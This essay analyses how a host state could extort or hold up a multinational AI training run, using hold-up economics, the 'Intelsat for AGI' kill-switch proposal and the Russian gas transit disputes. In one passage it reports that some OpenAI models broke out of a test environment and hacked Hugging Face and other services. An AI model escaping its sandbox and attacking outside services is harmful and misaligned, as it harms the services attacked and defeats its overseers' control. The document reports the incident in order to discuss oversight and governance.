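# Hold-up and extortion by states that can halt a shared AI training run

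## How a host state could hold up a shared training run

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. Over weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips process a very large body of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough chips to run them can use the model. The operators periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which they can resume training after a fault.

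Companies conduct AI training runs today, but several governments could conduct one together, contributing money, chips or land and using data centres in more than one country. They might spread the equipment because no single site has enough electricity, or because no member would accept having all of it on another member's soil. A host state is a government with some of the equipment on its territory. No such joint run exists yet, so any answer to whether a host could use its position to extract money, slow down a rival or halt the project until its demands are met must rest on economic theory and older ventures with a similar structure.

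### Ways to stop a run

The most ordinary way for a host state to halt the run is a legal order. A minister or regulator uses an energy, security or export-control law to order the data centre's operator to suspend work, and the staff comply because they are subject to that law. The partners can challenge the order in the host's courts, but the chips sit idle while the case is heard.

The members may also have agreed to a kill switch. "Intelsat for AGI", for example, proposes giving kill switches to nine governments. A switch could be a cryptographic key that every member must keep renewing for the training software to continue. Any member could then halt training at all the sites at once, including those abroad, by not renewing the key.

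Finally, the host can cut the electricity or the network cables, or put guards at the door, without anyone's agreement. These actions reach only the local site, but the host also keeps the machines, so the partners cannot ship them elsewhere. A treaty's wording can narrow the use of legal orders and switches. The treaty can also penalize physical interference, but it cannot remove the host's ability to interfere while the site stays there.

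The design of a shared run determines whether stopping one site stops the whole run. Sites that train one model together normally have to combine their adjustments to it at short intervals, so losing one site either stalls the others or forces them to continue with less computing power. If another site has a recent checkpoint and spare chips, the partners lose the work done since that checkpoint and the time needed to work around or replace the halted site (the switching time). If the only copy of the weights is on the host's territory, they lose the model. A host has a veto, meaning the power to stop the shared run or keep it stopped, to the extent that the others cannot continue without it.

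### Hold-up and quasi-rent

Hold-up means demanding better terms after one's partners have made investments they cannot recover elsewhere. According to *The holdup game* (2020), the economist Victor Goldberg introduced the modern use of the word in 1976. His example was a firm choosing where to build a plant. The firm can pick among several suppliers before it builds, but afterwards the supplier it chose faces less competition and can "hold up" the firm.

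*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the standard worked example. The owner of a printing press has installed it for a publisher who pays $5,500 a day. Running the press costs the owner $1,500 a day, and its purchase price, spread over its life, adds $4,000 a day, so he just breaks even. If he moved the press elsewhere, it would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. The quasi-rent is what an investment earns in its present use above what it would earn in its next best use, which here is $5,500 less $1,500 less $1,000, or $3,000 a day.

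B may not be able to capture all of that. A second publisher, C, would pay $3,500 for the press where it stands. That offer is the owner's outside option, meaning what the owner can get without a deal with B. B can therefore force the rent down to just above $3,500 and take almost $2,000 a day. Without C, the whole $3,000 would be at risk. Competition before the press was installed does not protect the owner, because the cost of moving the press arises only once it is installed.

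The press owner can also threaten the publisher, and this case is closer to that of a host state. A newspaper that misses a day's printing loses that day's sales for good, so the press owner can demand a higher rent by threatening to withdraw the press. Book publishers can wait, and can use a press anywhere in the country. Klein and colleagues use this difference to explain why newspaper publishers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not. A shared training run is somewhat like a newspaper. The buildings and grid connections cannot move, the chips can move only slowly and with the host's consent, and a model that would lead the field if finished this spring may be unremarkable by autumn. The host is also exposed if it has built a power station for the site, since the partners could threaten to leave.

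Oliver Williamson had been working on a related argument since 1971. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Economic Governance* (2009) summarises it, a buyer and a seller begin in a "thick" market with many possible partners, and a specific investment makes the market "thin", so that each depends on the other. The larger the quasi-rent, the more both sides spend haggling over it and the more they lose if they fail to agree. Williamson expected firms to respond by merging, so that a manager's authority replaces the bargaining.

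Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, argued that a merger changes who holds residual rights of control, the right to decide everything about an asset that the contract leaves open. If a contract between a publisher and a printer has no clause on a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one. In their model the two sides always reach an efficient bargain, but the one who can refuse gets more of the gain. The damage comes earlier, when each side decides how much to invest. Each puts half the weight on what it would receive if the talks broke down, even though in the model they never do. Hold-up can therefore cost a shared training run a good deal even if no one ever halts it, because partners who foresee such talks would put less into equipment on the host's soil, or pay for standby capacity that they would not otherwise want.

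Common ownership, the remedy this literature studies most, is largely unavailable to states. Even if a consortium buys the chips and the building, the host keeps jurisdiction over the land they sit on, and that jurisdiction is the most important residual right.

### The dispute over Fisher Body

For two decades economists illustrated hold-up with the history of General Motors and its supplier Fisher Body. In 1919 the two companies signed a ten-year contract under which General Motors would buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher at cost plus 17.6 per cent. This commitment protected Fisher's investment in new capacity. According to Klein and colleagues, it also left General Motors vulnerable to exploitation by Fisher once demand soared, because the price was too high and Fisher refused to build plants next to General Motors' assembly plants. In their account, the relationship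 became intolerable, and General Motors bought out Fisher in 1926.

Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, called the story factually wrong. General Motors had already bought 60 per cent of Fisher in 1919 and acquired only the rest in 1926. From 1922 onwards, Fisher built its plants near General Motors' own, in Pontiac, St. Louis, Flint, Lansing and elsewhere. The Fisher brothers also sat on General Motors' board and executive committee, which makes it implausible that they would have deliberately raised its costs. Coase concluded, "There is no evidence that a holdup occurred." Two other papers in the same journal issue supported his view. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, attributed the purchase mainly to fears that the brothers would leave, and Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, found that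 the relationship was one of trust rather than opportunism.

In his replies, Benjamin Klein has given different accounts of when and how Fisher held up General Motors. Klein (2000), in *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, conceded that Fisher generally built close to General Motors up to 1924 and said that the contract worked well in those years. He placed the hold-up in 1925–26, when Fisher refused to build a body plant in Flint. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, moved it to 1922, when Fisher threatened not to build the adjacent plants and then built them in return for General Motors' paying half of the additional capital. The price formula had been set to cover Fisher's capital costs and did not change, so Fisher's profit rose. Klein distinguishes the threat to build inefficient plants from the hold-up itself, in which Fisher obtained a better contract and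 no plant ended up in the wrong place.

Changing the date does not help Klein's historical case. Both men accept that General Motors paid for some of the plants, but they now disagree about how to interpret this. Klein thinks Fisher extracted the payment as a concession, while Coase thinks it was normal practice, because in his experience customers usually paid for equipment dedicated to their own use. He cites a 1922 memorandum in which the two companies discussed the financing quite amicably. The Flint refusal can also be interpreted in two ways, because Fisher had other customers, whom it could supply more cheaply from Detroit.

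The 60 per cent stake did not give General Motors control, because until October 1924 its shares were held in a voting trust whose four trustees, two from each side, had to agree unanimously. A majority stake in a shared project likewise gives little control if another party has a veto. If Klein is right that two well-informed parties will usually settle, hold-up will mostly take the form of altered terms, and counting actual halts will miss most of it.

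The general theory does not depend on Fisher Body. Paul Joskow's studies of American coal, which the Royal Swedish Academy cites, found that contracts between mines and power stations were longer and more detailed when the two sides depended more on each other, lasting up to fifty years in extreme cases. This is good evidence that firms take precautions against hold-up, but little evidence of how often hold-up happens despite them. It is also consistent with Coase's broader view that contracts and the prospect of future business are usually enough to prevent it. His example was A. O. Smith, a maker of car frames that sold mainly to General Motors and got on well with it for decades.

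### What a host may want from a halt

A host may halt a run, or threaten to, to win a concession such as money, a larger share of the model's use, a seat on the board, or something unrelated to AI. Such a host wants the run to resume once the partners have conceded. The threat is extortion if the host makes it only to win the concession and does not otherwise want the halt.

A host may also want the delay itself. It or an ally may have a national AI company that competes with the project, or it may fear the military advantage that the model would give another member. Such a host would accept payment for an early restart only if the payment were worth more to it than the delay.

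Or the host may believe that the run is dangerous, for example because tests on a checkpoint suggest that the model deceives its operators or could help someone build a weapon. Stopping the run for that reason is a safety halt. It should end when there is evidence that the danger never existed, or when a change removes the danger.

All of these can look the same from outside, because the chips stop and the host cites a safety concern, the reason least likely to provoke retaliation. A stop ordered for gain and presented as a safety halt is a pretextual halt. Similar pretexts are common in commerce. In the printing example, the publisher claims that business is bad, and the press owner claims breakdowns or high maintenance costs. Klein and colleagues note that such behaviour is hard to prove and therefore hard to litigate. Danger in a half-trained model is probably harder to verify than a broken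 press, because experts can honestly disagree about what a test result means and the host may say that its evidence is secret.

What ends the halt can reveal something about the host's motives, for example if the host restarts after a payment with no change to the model, or finds a new fault each time the partners correct the last. But these signs come late, and a host can obscure them. It can ask for a copy of the weights "for inspection", which is both a reasonable safety demand and a valuable concession. A government may also have mixed motives, with a safety institute that worries about the tests and an economics ministry that welcomes the delay. A hold-up also does not require a lie. Klein objects to Williamson's description of opportunism as self-interest pursued with guile, arguing that a hold-up requires only an unforeseen event that the contract does not cover and a reputation not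 valuable enough to restrain the party that benefits. The Fisher Body case gives little reason for optimism about identifying a host's motives, since economists with access to court testimony and company minutes still disagree about why the supplier did not want to build a plant.

### The price of a halt

To estimate how much a host could get, suppose that the partners lose P for each day of a halt. The host loses H a day, from missed fees and electricity sales and from the delay to the model in which it has a share. It also gains R a day from the partners' delay, for instance because a national company catches up.

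If talks fail and the halt goes ahead, the partners are worse off by P a day and the host's position changes by R − H. If they agree on a payment and the run continues, nobody bears these costs and the host forgoes R. Agreement is therefore worth P + H − R a day to the two sides together. The equal-split rule gives each side what it would have had without a deal, plus half of this sum. For the host that makes (R − H) + (P + H − R)/2, so the payment per day of halt avoided is

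(P − H + R)/2.

Grossman and Hart use the same 50:50 rule as a simplification. It is the Nash bargaining solution for two parties who can transfer money. Other splits are possible, because any payment between R − H, the least the host would accept, and P, the most the partners would pay, leaves neither side worse off than a halt would. With more than two parties, economists often use the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over all the orders in which they could join.

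With invented figures of P = 10 and H = 4, in millions of dollars a day, the payment moves with R as follows.

| Host's gain from delay (R) | Least the host accepts (R − H) | Most the partners pay (P) | Equal-split payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 10 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 14 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 11 | 10 | no deal |

If R exceeds P + H, which is 14 here, the host values the delay more than the partners value avoiding it, so no payment can satisfy both. Below that point, the time the partners need to switch sites limits the total the host can demand. A host with R = 0 could ask for $3 million for each day of switching time, which comes to $270 million if the partners need ninety days and $90 million if they need thirty.

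A host's sincere fear of danger counts in the same way as R, because it adds to what the host gains from a halt. A very worried host will refuse every offer, and the partners will see it as a determined rival. A somewhat worried host would accept a large enough payment and let the run continue, so a bargain that suits both sides may prevent a justified halt. If the partners came to believe in the danger themselves, P would shrink and the two sides would have little left to argue about.

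The formula assumes that the host will halt the run if its partners refuse. That threat is credible if, when the moment comes, the host would rather carry it out than back down. It would if R is above H. With R = 0, as in the first row of the table, the host loses 4 a day by halting and gains nothing, so partners who were sure of this would pay nothing and wait. An extorting host in that position has to change its own incentives or bluff. To change its incentives, it can pass a law that suspends the site automatically on a certain date, publicly stake the government's standing on the demand, or accept a loss now so that partners take it seriously in later disputes. Bluffing is possible because the partners do not know R and H exactly. The Royal Swedish Academy points to bargaining models in which this kind of posturing destroys much of what the parties are bargaining over, so a threat that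 nobody wanted to carry out can end in a real halt.

A threat can be credible even if carrying it out would be illegal. Klein and colleagues note that the press owner can credibly threaten to remove his press, even if a court might forbid it, because a very short interruption seriously harms a newspaper. In their analysis, future business is a stronger restraint than the law, since a party that cheats loses the profit it expected from later dealings. This restraint breaks down when both sides know which deal is the last. Near the end of a training run, the partners have sunk the most into it and the host has the least left to earn from it. The host still has something to lose if it expects to take part in the next model or relies on the same partners for trade and defence.

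## Nine governments with kill switches: the "Intelsat for AGI" proposal

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a shared training project in enough detail to check it for hold-up. It is a research note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might manage the arrival of very capable AI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The author calls the note "more like work-in-progress" than Forethought's usual publications and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. Those details still matter because a host's leverage depends on who holds a switch and what happens after someone uses it.

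The author names the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation through which the United States and its allies ran communications satellites from 1964. Its nine founding members would include the Five Eyes, who already share intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. For the other four, the author suggests the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, all of which the semiconductor industry depends on. Taiwan is also essential to that industry, but the author leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later.

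Founders would pay for the project in proportion to their equity and hire one or more AI companies to do the training. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. Half of the computing equipment would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. If the eight allies split their half equally, each would host about 6 per cent of the total.

### How the votes add up

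Votes are allocated by equity, of which the United States would hold 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent. The 15 per cent must be the eight allies' combined share, because a further 10 per cent goes to countries that obey the ban on outside training and non-founders can buy the remaining 23 per cent. Each ally would get just under 1.9 per cent if they divided their share equally.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. In the note's main text, a major decision needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Any four founders can therefore block a major decision, even if together they own only 7.5 per cent of the equity. The project would also encrypt the finished model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed.

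| Decision | What it needs | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | Half of the votes | The United States alone |
| Major decision (main text) | Two thirds of the votes and six founders | The United States alone, or any four founders |
| Major decision (draft treaty) | Two thirds of the votes | The United States alone, or allies together with non-founders |
| Decrypting the weights (main text) | Six founders | Any four founders |

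The plain-English draft treaty in the note's appendix leaves out the count of founders. This omission matters because companies can buy equity but cannot vote, and the draft does not specify whether the two-thirds threshold for major decisions applies to voting shares or to all equity. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent on offer and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and could pass every major decision alone. If all equity counted, it would need nearly 15 points more, which is almost exactly what the eight allies hold together.

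Neither the main text nor the draft treaty lists starting, pausing or stopping a training run among the major decisions. The main text lists the AI's values, the release of the weights and the deployment of models. The draft treaty adds others, such as choosing the company, making amendments and enforcing the project's agreements. Both lists are open-ended, but a decision to keep training looks like an ordinary one, which the United States could make against the wishes of all eight allies. They could not vote to pause the run, because all shareholders other than the United States together hold 48 per cent.

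The draft treaty provides one other way to pause a run. It requires the project to follow a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules on the safeguards a developer must have before moving to more capable models. The policy would need two thirds of the votes to pass, and members could write conditions for a halt into it. Otherwise, an ally that wanted to stop a run would have to rely on its switch.

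### What the switches are for

The main text covers the switches in a single clause: the data centres would "have kill switches which leadership from all founding members have access to". They are meant to guard against defection by the United States, for example if it took full control of the data centres after the project had created AGI. The United States would be the largest host and the member best placed to rewrite the terms, because half of the equipment the allies had put money into would be on American soil. The switches are meant to let the allies take away what it would gain by doing so.

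The proposal does not specify whether one founder can act alone or several must act together, whether a switch stops one data centre or all of them, whether it pauses the machines or disables them permanently, or who may restart them. The draft treaty provides for neither kill switches nor split weights. A founder that signed it as written could halt only the equipment on its own territory, by legal or physical means. That power could still be considerable, because the draft allows the entire non-American half of the equipment to be in one country.

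In a footnote, the author accepts that the United States might not tolerate the switches and offers a milder variant, credited to Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its own at any time if it thought others were breaking the agreement. This settles who can act, since each founder acts alone but only on its own share. The variant is also a poor tool for extortion, because a founder that has destroyed its chips can't offer to restart the run for money, as it could if it had only paused the run. It could still threaten to destroy its chips, but carrying out the threat would destroy its own property and deprive the others of only part of their computing power.

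Requiring more founders to act together to use the original switches makes misuse less likely, but it also makes it easier for the United States to seize the project. If any one founder can stop the run, the United States would have to bribe or intimidate all eight allies before it could safely seize the project, but each ally could also use the switch for its own ends. As an invented example, suppose that the eight allies act independently, and that each has a 2 per cent chance of misusing its switch in a given year and a 50 per cent chance of daring to use it after an American seizure. If one ally is enough to stop the run, there is a 15 per cent chance of misuse each year and a 99.6 per cent chance that someone responds to a seizure. If two must act together, the chance of misuse falls to 1 per cent, while the chance of a response falls only to 96.5 per cent. If four must act, the chance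 of a response drops to 64 per cent.

On these figures a rule of two is clearly better than a rule of one. But the figures generously assume that the allies act independently. American pressure would fall on all of them at once, so the real chance of a response would probably fall faster as the required number of allies rises. Allies can also make demands together, and a group that agreed to seek a larger share of the profits would easily meet a threshold of two.

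To guard against an American seizure, the switch must keep the machines off even when the US government has soldiers in the building and engineers at the racks. The partners could not override such a switch if an ally used it for extortion. The switching time in an extortion would be roughly the time the United States would need to defeat the switch in a seizure, unless the partners could find other chips sooner. Making the switch easier to bypass would reduce how much an ally could extort, but it would also weaken the guard against the United States.

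Restarting may be harder still. If the rule about decrypting the weights also covers saved checkpoints, six founders would have to release their parts before the operators could load a checkpoint and resume. One ally could then stop the run and, with three others, keep it stopped by withholding their parts. The United States would be outvoted despite its 52 per cent, because the rule counts founders, not shares.

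The original Intelsat dealt with a similar risk by limiting how long European members could block some decisions. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025) describes the interim agreements of 1964, which initially gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so with their support the United States could then go ahead without Europe. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

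Intelsat's members also had the right to own and operate the ground stations on their territory, but a country that closed its station would mainly have cut off its own traffic, while the satellites kept serving everyone else. Forethought's proposal copies Intelsat's weighted voting but adds a power to halt the whole system, which no Intelsat member had, and sets no time limit on it like the 60 days.

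An alternative is to put everything in one place, with no national switches. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single, highly secure facility, in a politically neutral location, that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its staff could abort training if a model showed signs of dangerous capabilities. Only one government, the host, could physically stop the run, but it could stop all of it. A neutral host might be less likely to favour one member over another, but it could still ask for money.

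### What one halt would be worth

Suppose the project has $40 billion of equipment and writes it off evenly over four years (1,460 days). Each day that all of it stands idle then wastes $27.4 million. Suppose also that an allied host that halts the run bears 10 per cent of this loss and gains nothing from the delay. In the equal-split formula, P is $24.7 million, H is $2.7 million and R is zero, so the payment is about $11 million for each day of halt avoided. If the partners need 30 days to replace the site or get around the switch, the host could ask for about $329 million.

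If the host can stop only its own site, the run loses a tenth of its computing power and continues at 90 per cent of its former speed. The daily loss falls to $2.7 million and the 30-day demand to about $33 million. In this example, the power to stop everyone's machines is worth ten times as much to an extorting host as the power to stop only its own.

The host would probably bear less than the assumed 10 per cent of the loss. An ally with an equal share of the founders' 15 per cent would own under 1.9 per cent of the project, and might bear no more than that share of the loss. It could then demand about $396 million. It would have invested about $750 million in the $40 billion of equipment, so one successful threat would recover more than half of its investment.

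| Case | Loss per day | Equal-split payment per day | Demand for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run stops, host bears 10% | $27.4 million | $11.0 million | $329 million |
| Whole run stops, host bears 1.9% | $27.4 million | $13.2 million | $396 million |
| Run continues at 90% speed, host bears 10% | $2.7 million | $1.1 million | $33 million |
| $100 billion of equipment, whole run stops, host bears 10% | $68.5 million | $27.4 million | $822 million |
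| $1 trillion of equipment, whole run stops, host bears 10% | $685 million | $274 million | $8.2 billion |

A figure of $40 billion is close to the cost of one of the largest AI sites of 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Oracle reported to buy 400,000 Nvidia chips for first Stargate data center* (2025) cited a Financial Times report that Oracle was spending that sum on chips for a data centre it was building in Abilene, Texas, for the AI company OpenAI. *AI data centers updates*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates the cost of whole sites, including the buildings and power supply. It put the Abilene site at $31.2 billion in November 2026, and a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic, another AI company, at $39.3 billion in October 2026. The estimate for the whole Abilene site is lower than the reported price of its chips, so neither figure is strong evidence on its own, but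 both are of the same order of magnitude.

A shared project would probably be larger. Forethought's author wants it to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times the size of any that would otherwise happen. Epoch AI forecasts in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that Microsoft's Fairwater site alone will cost more than $100 billion when complete. Forethought's author also expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if the growth in computing continues. Equipment worth that much would raise the demand for a 30-day halt to about $8.2 billion.

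These calculations all assume that the host wants the run to continue. If it gains more than $27.4 million a day from the delay, it would prefer the halt to any payment the partners could sensibly make. Members have agreed not to train frontier models outside the project, so an ally should have no national champion that profits from a stoppage. But a country outside the project that was trying to catch up might pay a founder to stop the run. For a 30-day halt, it would have to offer only a little more than $822 million, the whole cost of the delay in the basic example. A great power could afford that, and might also offer trade or military support that nobody could easily trace to the halt.

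Writing off equipment is only a rough measure of what the partners lose. It is too high if they can use the idle chips for other work, such as running already trained models, or if they save a lot of electricity. It is too low if the finished model would have earned more than the equipment cost, or if being first matters in itself. The last possibility could change the result most.

### Whether a month's delay is costly

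A month looks like a long time in commercial AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. Since February 2024, when GPT-4 lost first place after about a year, the lead on the index has changed hands 17 times and the median leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A model that might have led for 49 days would lead for only 19 if it came out 30 days late and its rivals kept to their schedules.

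This overstates the harm from delay because it counts models rather than companies. In Epoch AI's list of record holders, for example, OpenAI's o3-pro replaced OpenAI's o3, which did OpenAI no harm. The gaps between leaders are also small. The highest score in the same data has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 30-day halt would amount to about 1.2 points of progress. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 150 points, with an uncertainty range of 147 to 156, so a month's delay would be hard to detect in any single model's score.

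OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 supports the same conclusion. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that in July some of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, acknowledged that the company had delayed parts of the development and release of its next model, Astra. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later.

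OpenAI's pause shows that a leading company can stop some of its most important training for two weeks, and a larger run for longer, and still release a major model soon afterwards. But OpenAI chose when to stop and what to exempt, continued smaller training runs and evaluations throughout, and knew it could restart whenever it was satisfied. A government acting against the operators' wishes would offer none of these advantages, and if it wanted money it would pick the worst moment for them. The large run that OpenAI held back was for future versions of Astra, so some of the pause's effects may appear only in later models.

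There is also evidence that developers fear being set back if they pause alone. Anthropic had committed to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It would have had less reason to withdraw the commitment if it had expected a pause to set it back only slightly.

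Forethought's project would face less of the competition that makes delay so damaging for these companies. If members keep to the ban, only countries outside it could overtake them. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI. A 30-day halt would use up a quarter of the smallest of these leads. The author wants the project to have a monopoly partly so that it has room to slow down, and expects great benefits from being able to stop work for several months when necessary. If the project can pause for safety, it can also wait out an extorting host, which reduces what the host can demand.

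But the monopoly also makes a halt more damaging. A company whose training run fails can buy access to a rival's model, but the partners in this project would have closed down the rivals. They could only give in or break up the project and start again, which would take far longer than 30 days. The lead over China could also shrink if the ban holds back the members' own companies. A single short halt would probably cost the partners about the value of the wasted equipment. In a halt of four months or more, they could lose their lead, and the amount they would pay to avoid that would have little to do with what the chips cost.

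### Whether a small ally would dare

Many people would find this scenario implausible. New Zealand depends on the United States for intelligence and on good relations with all the other founders for trade. It would be reckless to risk this for $396 million, which is trivial compared with what a country could lose if it were shut out of AGI. The United States could also punish New Zealand within the project's rules. It makes ordinary decisions alone, so it could place new equipment elsewhere and leave the host with an empty building. The proposal prescribes exclusion from all AI-related trade for outside countries that defy the ban on frontier training, and the partners would surely consider the same penalty for a founder that extorted them.

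The draft treaty does not clearly allow the partners to punish a state for halting the run. Countries keep their good standing if they refrain from unauthorised training and from cyberattacks or "other aggressive action" against members. Using a switch the project provided is neither of the first two, and the partners would have to argue that it is the third. The draft treats enforcement as a major decision. If the founder count in the main text applied to it, the halting state and three sympathetic founders could block any penalty. The United States would still have many ways to punish the ally informally, but the ally could claim with some justification that it had broken no rule.

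Some allies are less exposed than New Zealand. The United States relies on the Netherlands because the Dutch company ASML makes equipment for producing advanced chips that nobody else can currently supply. Hadshar argues that such dependence gives allies more bargaining power over AGI than they had over satellites, when the United States led in every important technology. Forethought's author goes further and lists threats that allies might use to bring the United States into the project. They could refuse to supply chips or the machines that make them, sell to China, or close their markets to American AI. The author concedes that many such demands are unlikely now, but thinks they would become likelier if governments came to believe that AGI was close and that whoever lacked it risked "total disempowerment".

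That reasoning still applies after the treaty is signed. A government desperate enough to threaten the United States to get into the project might also threaten it to get a larger share of the results. The author adds that threats need not be very credible when the demand is small, since the United States loses little by agreeing. If a host demanded a modest sum or extra access to the model, its partners might likewise agree rather than find out whether it was bluffing.

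The claim that a small ally would never dare to halt the run is also a problem for the proposal. If it were always true, the United States could seize the project knowing that nobody would respond. A defender of the switches can answer that an ally in a working project has a great deal to lose by misbehaving, whereas after an American seizure it would already have lost most of what it hoped to gain and would have little reason to hold back. This is a good answer to the worry about extortion for money. It is less convincing if an ally believes that the United States is gradually taking over, or that the model is becoming dangerous, and uses its switch before the others agree that anything is wrong. The Hugging Face incident shows that a host may have real grounds for alarm, and a host that wanted something else could cite similar grounds.

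An ally could also gain from its switch without using it. The draft treaty is interim, and its members must replace it within five years of the creation of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The founders of Intelsat made a similar promise in 1964, when the Europeans expected American dominance to decline and their own position to improve. The permanent agreements that came into force in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and moved management of the system from an American company to Intelsat itself. The allies obtained these changes even though they could not switch off any satellites. In the equivalent talks over AGI, each ally might be able to stop the whole project, and the United States would have to take that into account even if nobody mentioned it.

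## Russian gas through Ukraine and Belarus

For three decades Russia sold gas to Europe through pipelines that other states could close. The Soviet Union had laid those pipes across its own republics. When it broke up in 1991, Russia kept most of the gas fields, and Ukraine came to own the pipes that carried almost all the exports. Pirani, Stern and Yafimava (2009) explain in *The Russo-Ukrainian gas dispute of January 2009* that the two countries depended on each other. Russia needed the reliable revenue from European sales, and Ukraine's factories and heating systems ran on gas it could not replace.

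In the 1990s Russia and Ukraine bartered gas for transit. Ukraine fell behind with its payments, gas disappeared from the export pipes, and Russia cut off Ukraine's own supply several times. Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, looked for a route that avoided Ukraine. *Investment Options and Bargaining Power the Eurasian Supply Chain for Natural Gas* (Hubert and Ikonnikova, 2009) reports that Belarus agreed in 1993 to lease Gazprom land for a new pipeline to Poland and Germany. That pipeline, Yamal 1, opened in 1998 and gave Russia a second export route, though Belarus could close it.

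### From the Belarus dispute to the two-week cut

In 2002 Gazprom agreed to sell gas to Belarus at Russia's low domestic price. Belarus was to settle its debts by handing over a controlling stake in its pipeline company, but never did. In January 2004 they failed to agree on a price, and Gazprom stopped the deliveries meant for Belarus, which then began taking gas from the export pipeline. Russia responded by stopping all gas transit through Belarus, which cut off Poland, Germany and Russia's Baltic enclave, Kaliningrad. They settled before customers in the West ran short, but Hubert and Ikonnikova write that the crisis led Russia to look for ways to avoid transit countries.

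The dispute with Ukraine two years later followed a similar course. Gazprom wanted Ukraine to pay the "netback" price, which is the price at the European border minus the cost of getting the gas there. Pirani and colleagues estimate this at about $210 per thousand cubic metres for 2006, while Ukraine had paid at most $80 the year before. On 1 January 2006 Russia held back the gas meant for Ukraine but kept sending the gas meant for Europe. Ukraine took gas from the European share, and supplies to some central European countries fell briefly. Ukrainian officials denied taking it, but Pirani and colleagues see no other explanation for the shortfall unless Gazprom had failed to deliver the gas. Russia gave way within days under pressure from its western customers. Ukraine paid $95 that year, less than half the netback price.

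In 2007 Gazprom got part of what it wanted from Belarus, which agreed to sell it half of the pipeline network in return for a slower rise in gas prices. Ukraine could not easily make the same bargain, because Ukrainian law forbade privatising the country's network.

Ukraine's contracts ran out again on 31 December 2008. Gazprom claimed it was owed about $2.2 billion. Naftogaz, Ukraine's state gas company, paid $1.5 billion on 30 December and disputed the rest. The gap in the price talks widened as Ukraine raised its offer from $201 to $235 and Gazprom raised its demand from $250 to $450, according to *Russian Gas, Ukrainian Pipelines, and European Supply Security* (Westphal, 2009). On 31 December, the head of Naftogaz apparently wrote to Gazprom that Ukraine might treat gas sent for transit as the property of an "unidentified owner" and confiscate it.

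Gazprom stopped Ukraine's supply the next morning and went on pumping gas for Europe. Ukraine kept some of that gas to power the compressors that push gas through the pipes, and said that without a contract it was entitled to. Gazprom called this theft. On 5 January Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, agreed on television to reduce the flow. By 7 January no gas was flowing. Gazprom said Ukraine had closed the pipes, while Naftogaz said Gazprom had stopped pumping. Europe lost about a third of its daily gas imports, according to FEEM's *Russia-Ukraine-Europe gas crisis of January 2009*, and people in parts of the Balkans could not heat their homes.

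European Union monitors were in place by 12 January, but the gas did not return. Gazprom offered to restart deliveries through one entry point, Sudzha. Ukraine refused because it had reversed the flow in its pipes to carry gas from storage in the west to cities in the south and east, and accepting the offer would have deprived those cities of gas. Pirani and colleagues doubt that Ukraine could have improvised such a reversal, as does Westphal, and both conclude that it had prepared for a stoppage.

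The dispute ended on 19 January with two ten-year contracts, one for supply and one for transit. Ukraine would pay 80 per cent of a European price in 2009 and the full price from 2010. The fee it charged for transit would stay the same for a year and then rise. Westphal judges that Gazprom did better out of the agreements than Naftogaz.

### Nord Stream and the end of transit

In late 2005, a German-Russian consortium had announced a direct pipeline under the Baltic Sea, later named Nord Stream. Its two pipes opened in 2011 and 2012 and could carry 55 billion cubic metres a year, almost half of what Ukraine had carried to Europe in 2008. The 2009 transit contract set a minimum of 110 billion cubic metres a year through Ukraine. Pirani and colleagues found that promise "very strange", given Russia's plans to bypass the country, and Westphal pointed out that no clause obliged Gazprom to pay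 for capacity it did not use.

Russia and Ukraine signed their next transit contract, for five years, in December 2019. It provided for 65 billion cubic metres in 2020 and only 40 billion in each later year. Russia was already building a second pair of pipelines under the Baltic, Nord Stream 2, which it finished in 2021. Germany suspended approval of the pipelines in February 2022, two days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and they never went into service.

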